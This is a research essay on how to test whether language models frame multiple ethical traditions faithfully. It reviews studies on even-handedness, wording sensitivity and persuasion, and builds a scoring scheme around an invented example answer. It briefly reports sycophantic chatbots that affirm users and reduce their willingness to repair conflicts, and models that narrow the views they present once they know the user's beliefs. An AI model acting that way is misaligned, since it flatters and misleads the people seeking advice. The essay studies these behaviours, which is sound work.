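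Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) scored slightly higher, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. On a separate measure of whether answers acknowledged opposing views, Opus 4.1 scored 46% and Sonnet 4.5 28%. So a model can treat two sides equally while giving each user only one of them, although someone who requests a persuasive essay may want that.

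Matched requests would be a useful way to test whether a model implicitly ranks ethical traditions. A tester could ask for the best Kantian case for staying with the father, then for the best Confucian case, and compare how much effort the model put into each. Comparing every pair among seven traditions would take 21 comparisons per dilemma, instead of the one needed for two traditions. But the method only detects unequal treatment. If a model caricatured Kant and Confucius equally, it would score as perfectly even-handed. The method also can't detect whether the model would have omitted a position, because the tester has already named the positions.

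### Arguments models avoid and words that move them

A model that won't argue for a position can't make the strongest case for it. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) looked for such limits in 27 models. They told each model to take on eight extreme political personas, such as a left-wing authoritarian, and to write short essays on the 62 statements in a popular political quiz. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated whether each essay agreed with its statement. The researchers then plotted the results on a map with an economic axis and a social one, and calculated how much of the map each model's essays reached.

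The share ranged from under 1% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-5 mini at 62.5%. Later models generally reached more of the map than earlier ones. Most models argued readily for extreme left-wing and socially liberal positions, but seldom reached strongly authoritarian ones or positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe the models as "unwilling or unable" to argue for these views, but the test can't be used to distinguish unwillingness from inability. The map may also understate what some models can do. An essay that argued well for a position but acknowledged an objection might be scored "agree" instead of "strongly agree", which would place the model closer to the centre. There were no human-written essays for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the map a skilled debater would cover.

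Reluctance of this kind could make a model's account of an ethical tradition subtly inaccurate. The model might soften the tradition's less popular claims, for example that a daughter should put her father's wishes before her own, until most modern readers would agree with them. The answer would offend nobody, but some traditional believers would not recognise their view in it.

The user's wording can also affect which side a model takes. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote each question in two versions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". These are the shares of matched pairs in which the change of terms reversed the side the model supported:

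| Models | Multiple choice (%) | Written answers (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Three closed-source models | 7.3 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

Reversals were much rarer in written answers, which are closer to ordinary use. The 9.8% figure is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model judged the answers. Nearly all the reversals among the closed models came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

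Some of this sensitivity is defensible, since the contested terms aren't exact synonyms and a word like "illegal" adds a claim. The effect of the user's politics is harder to defend. The models' average answers to the same question differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on whether a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative.

Both results concern which side a model takes, and a model could change sides while still describing each side accurately. But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) provides some evidence that models also cover fewer viewpoints once they know what the user believes. If the woman writes that she would be "abandoning" her father, a model may tell her less about the traditions that would permit her to go.

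### Adherents or scholars?

OvertonBench and the ideological Turing test have people who hold a view judge whether an account of it is faithful. MoReBench and the tests on Islamic law rely on experts instead, and each approach introduces different errors.

The case for asking adherents is that a steelman must use terms they would accept, and only they can say whether it does. They may also notice things a scholar would let pass. A practising Catholic is quite likely to object to the phrase "tradition may make you feel obliged", even if the answer gets all the doctrine right.

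But adherents often don't know their tradition's best arguments. Many people believe roughly that the right action is the one that helps most, but few of them have heard Railton's reply to the charge that utilitarians neglect their families, so an answer that omits it might seem complete to them. A Hanafi who has never studied the law of marriage might even mark a correct description of it as wrong. Caplan saw a version of this problem and thought a fair test should compare intellectuals with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers.

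Adherents may also prefer a flattering account to an accurate one. OvertonBench asks people whether an answer represents their perspective, and someone could say yes because the answer leaves out an awkward part of their tradition's teaching. Others openly disagree with the official teaching. Most American Catholics reject the Church's ban on contraception, so many of them would give an accurate summary of the ban a low rating.

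The choice hardly arises for some traditions, such as Scanlonian contractualism, whose self-described adherents are almost all philosophers. Confucianism poses a different difficulty. Many people live by ideas about filiality that come from Confucius without thinking of themselves as Confucians, so a tester who recruited only self-described Confucians would miss most of the people whose lives the tradition has shaped.

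Scholars know the texts and the internal disputes, so they are better judges of accuracy, but they don't speak for adherents. They tend to prefer the systematic version of a view, as critics of Metz's account of African ethics complain, and some study traditions they don't hold. The choice of scholars also matters, and MoReBench's came mostly from three English-speaking countries.

Replacing both groups with a language model would be cheaper, but it could introduce the bias the test is meant to detect. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers when writing about disputed questions but took sides when acting as judges, and often used utilitarian reasoning on moral dilemmas.

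Scholars are better at judging whether a claim about a tradition is true and whether the tradition's strongest argument is missing, while adherents are better at judging tone and whether the account describes anything they would live by. When the two groups disagree, an answer can often satisfy both if it makes clear whose view it is reporting. For example, "The Catholic Church forbids contraception, though most American Catholics disagree" is accurate by a theologian's standards, and a Catholic who uses contraception can recognize her own view in it.

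## How to test whether a framing is faithful

Scholars and adherents may both accept a model's statement of their tradition even when the whole answer leaves out other positions or favours one of them. A full test therefore also needs to measure omission and implicit ranking. Researchers have already tried most parts of such a test separately. A combined test could work as follows for the woman with the ailing father.

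### Setting the standard first

The testers write down what a good framing would contain before they see any model's answer. They ask a few adherents and a few scholars from each of the seven traditions what the woman ought to hear. Suppose the replies yield three main points per tradition, 21 in all. The Confucian points might be that children should respect their parents as well as support them, that they may object to what their parents do, and that they should have a set destination when they travel far.

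A list drawn from models' own answers, like the one in MoralLens, would miss anything models never mention. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) also used a list fixed in advance. A bot checked ten-minute group discussions against a list of arguments about AI in healthcare and added the missing ones. Raters should be able to add unlisted points, but only for answers collected later.

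The recruits also write a short statement of their own tradition's view, to compare with the model's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 51 people write advice and gave GPT-4 comparable instructions. The human writers earned £2 if a reader followed their advice. A framing test should instead pay writers when other adherents accept the statement as their own view, because a persuasive statement can misrepresent a tradition.

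New raters then score every statement from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote it. Scholars rate its accuracy, and adherents rate how well it expresses what they believe. All the writers need the same word limit, or raters will recognize the models' statements by their length. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), human advisers wrote about 65 words per conversation and the chatbot wrote 525.

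### Scoring an invented answer

Suppose a model gives this framing and then advises the woman to take the job:

> Your faith may make you feel bound to honour your father. Confucians might want respectful care, though many find this dated. Kantians would ask about promises, but rules can be rigid. Care ethicists would ask who will wash and feed him. Communitarians may say you belong here, but towns change. Aristotelians would perhaps ask what a good daughter would do. Judged by its results, the job clearly does more good. It keeps your children in school and pays for someone to look in on your father. You could still visit him every month, and everyone would certainly be more secure.

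All the numbers in this table are invented, or are counts from the invented answer:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rated by scholars | model's average rating − human writers' average | 3.9 − 4.3 = −0.4 |
| Accuracy, rated by adherents | the same | 3.2 − 4.2 = −1.0 |
| Coverage of positions | positions raised ÷ positions on the list | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 |
| Coverage of points | points made ÷ points on the list | 9 ÷ 21 = 0.43 |
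| Length | share of words that would have to move to make all seven passages equal | 0.26 |
| Hedging | utilitarian passage's confidence − that of the rest | 5.0 − (−6.7) = 11.7 |
| Objections | average number per other position − number for utilitarianism | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Order | share of 20 runs with utilitarianism first − 1/7 | 0.05 − 0.14 = −0.09 |
| Last word | share of 20 runs with utilitarianism last − 1/7 | 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66 |
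| Guessing the advice | correct guesses from the framing − correct guesses from the dilemma alone | 0.92 − 0.58 = 0.34 |

The answer has perfect coverage if the tester counts positions, and perfect validity because it contains no invented positions. It does less well if the tester counts points, because it makes one point for each of six traditions and all three for utilitarianism.

The utilitarian passage takes up 40 of the 100 words, and the others take up ten each. The formula for length is:

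*length imbalance = ½ × the sum, over the seven positions, of |position's share of the words − 1/7|*

The hedging measure comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They counted words such as "clearly" as confident and words such as "perhaps" as tentative:

*confidence = 100 × (confident words − tentative words) ÷ total words*

If "may" and "might" also count as tentative, the utilitarian passage has two confident words in 40, and the other six have four tentative words in 60. A tester would need to pool many answers, because one "may" changes a ten-word sentence's score by 10. The word list also doesn't include "make you feel bound", probably the most slanted phrase in the answer, so people would have to look for phrases like that.

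Every answer has to put one position first and another last, so a single answer can't show a habit. The tester therefore runs the prompt 20 times. It isn't obvious whether first or last is the better place, so the table gives both.

In the guessing test, readers see the framing without the advice and guess which option the model recommended. Other readers guess from the dilemma alone, since people may guess correctly just because one option looks better. The framing and the advice have to come from the same answer, because a model may give different advice when asked in a different way. When Maier and colleagues asked their chatbot directly how to split a £97 prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts, but the donations it suggested to people in conversation averaged about £37.

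A low guessing score can result from an incoherent answer rather than a faithful framing. If the framing favors one option and the advice favors another, readers are likely to guess wrong.

Testers should report the measures separately because an average would hide what went wrong. If a tester averages coverage of positions with 1 minus the guessing score, the invented answer gets (1.00 + 0.66) ÷ 2 = 0.83. Another answer might describe five of the seven positions, but so evenly that its guessing score is 0.05. It gets (0.71 + 0.95) ÷ 2, also 0.83, even though it needs the two missing positions added while the invented answer needs a change of tone.

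### Controls

Repeat runs show how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models, all now dated, judge 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit. On repeat runs, the models' verdicts changed in 4% to 13% of cases. Small edits, such as changing the weather, reversed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within that range, but telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. A tester could therefore run the father's case once as the woman's own message and once as a story about her.

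The format of the request mattered even more. Only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three ways of asking, one of which imposed no format. Part of that drop is probably because free-form advice is hard to sort into five kinds of verdict. Two human annotators agreed only moderately when they tried (kappa 0.57). Still, a test of framing should use the open question, because that is how people ask for advice.

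A test should also ask the question both ways, as "Should I take the job?" and "Should I turn it down?" In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models statements that people in 14 dilemmas should, or should not, take some action. Four small open models disagreed with each version about three quarters of the time. Someone who thinks the action is allowed but not required could coherently reject both statements, but only one of 198 hand-coded answers took that view.

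Another control holds the content fixed. The tester gives the model the seven human-written statements and asks for a summary, so any new tilt comes from the summarising and not from gaps in the model's knowledge. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tried this with news interviews and product reviews. Four small, older models changed the overall tone in about 22% of summaries. In about 6%, the summary was noticeably closer to the first third of the text than to the middle third:

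*primacy score = share of summaries where similarity to the first third > similarity to the middle third + 0.05*

That score may partly reflect good summarising, because writers often put their main point first. Shuffling the seven statements removes this problem. If the first statement still gets the most space whatever it says, the model is biased towards position, but if the utilitarian statement gets the most space wherever it appears, the model is biased towards utilitarianism. Removing the names of the traditions can also show whether labels affect the space each one gets. If a Confucian statement gets more space without its label, the label was reducing its share.

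The tester can also shuffle the parts of the finished framing and have new readers guess the advice. If they guess as accurately as the earlier readers, the wording or length reveals the advice rather than the order.

Using models as judges would make these tests cheaper, but people from each tradition need to check the judges' ratings. Elkins and Chun found that a model judge turned abstentions into verdicts, so it might also report a preference in a balanced framing. Maier and colleagues had a person code a tenth of their conversations and dropped five items on which the model judge's agreement with that person was below a kappa of 0.60. That works for their purposes, but in a framing test, the items about tone might well be the first to fall below such a threshold, and the tester should have people rate those items instead of dropping them. An overall agreement figure can also hide poor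 agreement on one tradition. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time on six traditions and 50% of the time on Confucianism still averages 84%.

### Equal space or relevant space?

The length measure is often misleading because some traditions should get more space than others. If someone asks whether to eat the pork a friend has cooked, Jewish and Islamic law have detailed rules about it, while a contractualist has little to add. Giving them equal space would misrepresent what is at stake. Some views also need more explanation than others. Most readers will understand "add up the benefits" faster than *xiao* (filial piety).

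One solution is to ask the people who wrote the reference list how much room each position should get, and use their average shares in place of 1/7. If they give utilitarianism 25% and the others 12.5% each, the invented answer's length imbalance falls from 0.26 to 0.15. The utilitarian passage is still too long, but by less.

Traditions disagree about how relevant each view is to a dilemma. Each group on the panel may want more room for its own view, and a secular majority could vote to cut the religious position to a single line. It would be safer to report the range of panelists' proposals for how much of the answer each view should get, and fault an answer only when it falls outside that range.

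A second solution is to change the case and see whether the space given to each tradition changes with it, which requires no agreement on how much space each should get. If the woman adds that she promised her father to stay, the Kantian passage should grow, but no passage should grow if she adds that the job starts on a Tuesday. A model could pass this check and still give every tradition too little space, so the check works best alongside the panel.

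### Does a fair framing need a competent model?

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues recommend swapping details in this way for a different purpose. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026) describes the paper and includes comments from Joshua May, a philosopher and coauthor.

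Haas and colleagues argue that good performance doesn't establish competence. A model may only be repeating its training data (the facsimile problem) or guessing what people want to hear, and small changes in format can reverse its answer. They therefore want unfamiliar questions that a model can't get right by such guessing, and many versions of each scenario in which some changes matter morally and others don't. Since moral standards vary between cultures, they think the world may also need a joint effort to write tests for particular cultures.

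This is a good argument against treating a model as a moral expert just because its advice sounds wise. May goes further and says he doesn't believe current systems are morally competent. But he also says nobody has an adequate test yet, and if that's right, the argument supports doubting their competence more than denying it.

A framing can be faithful even if the model is only recalling what it has read. But it matters whether the model responds to the relevant features of a case, because any test covers only a sample of dilemmas, and a model that does this is more likely to do well on the rest. A model that had memorised one good paragraph on filial duty could pass on a dilemma about an ailing father, then repeat the paragraph to a daughter whose father beats her. So the test needs new dilemmas and versions of familiar ones with the details changed, but it doesn't have to settle whether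 the model understands them.

### Do readers follow the tilt?

Implicit ranking does more harm if it changes what people think. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues reported that a chatbot's advice strongly affected judgments about pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save five people. They repeated the experiment with 1,269 people, using the ChatGPT answers from the first study, in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025). When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70% of readers thought pushing was right, compared with 27% when it argued against. When readers saw only the advice, without the arguments, the figures were 77% and 23%, which did not differ significantly from the results with arguments. Because every reader got advice, the study can't show how far either kind of advice moved people from the view they would otherwise have held.

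In a more recent study of whole theories, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two GPT-4o chatbots, one that reasoned only as a deontologist and one only as a utilitarian. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. A harmful act did more good overall in only half the dilemmas, which allowed separate estimates of people's deontological and utilitarian leanings.

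| Difference between the two groups, in standard deviations | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological leaning | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian leaning | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These effects are large. Lyu and colleagues think participants internalised the arguments, but they saw the same 20 dilemmas each time and may simply have remembered their earlier verdicts.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group and asked about 11 new policies, such as legalising euthanasia. The deontological chatbot strengthened deontological leanings by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, and people with stronger deontological leanings were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot also shifted leanings, but without a similar effect on willingness to vote for the policies. These policy results depend on a statistical model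 of how leanings affect votes, so they are weaker evidence than a direct difference between groups.

Two other studies suggest the same thing but are easier to doubt. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), about a third of the 130 participants reversed their judgment of a trolley problem after reading a counterargument from ChatGPT. No comparison group answered twice without reading a counterargument, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot push 53 people's low ratings of immorality up and their high ratings down. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which could explain the changes. The control scenarios might not reveal this drift, because they mixed high and low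 ratings whose movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled this explanation out.

All of these chatbots argued for a side. The closest evidence on framing comes from Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health issues, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or none. Each summary moved attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation in its own direction. Placing the harm summary at the top of the page instead of the middle added 0.17, but placement made no significant difference for the benefit summary. So the choice of what to stress can move readers without explicit advice, and placement sometimes adds a little to the effect.

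Omission may have the same effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people that compared chatbots that affirmed what users had done in a conflict with chatbots that didn't. People who discussed a conflict of their own with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair things. The affirming answers mentioned the other person less often, but Cheng and colleagues didn't vary this separately, so it is only a possible cause.

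A preference seems to influence people less when it is stated openly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by a quarter of a standard deviation, while a label that only identified it as AI made almost no difference. Readers get no such warning when a ranking is implicit. Balance may also reduce influence. Among the 83 people in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 31% changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, compared with 59% after talking to one that always disagreed with them.

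People don't always change their behaviour when their judgments change. Maier and colleagues let people decide how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Average donations were £25.80 after advice from a chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant. Each average was uncertain by about £4 either way, so a modest effect remains possible. The chatbot affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that oppose a user's wishes.

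None of these experiments compared a tilted framing of several ethical traditions with an even one. A new experiment could show half the readers the invented answer without its advice, and the other half a version that makes the same points with equal length and neutral wording. Both groups would then say what the woman should do. If the tilt had an effect as small as the one Xu and colleagues found for placement, each group would need about 540 readers for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testers could also change one feature at a time to learn which of the ranking measures matter to readers, and drop the others.
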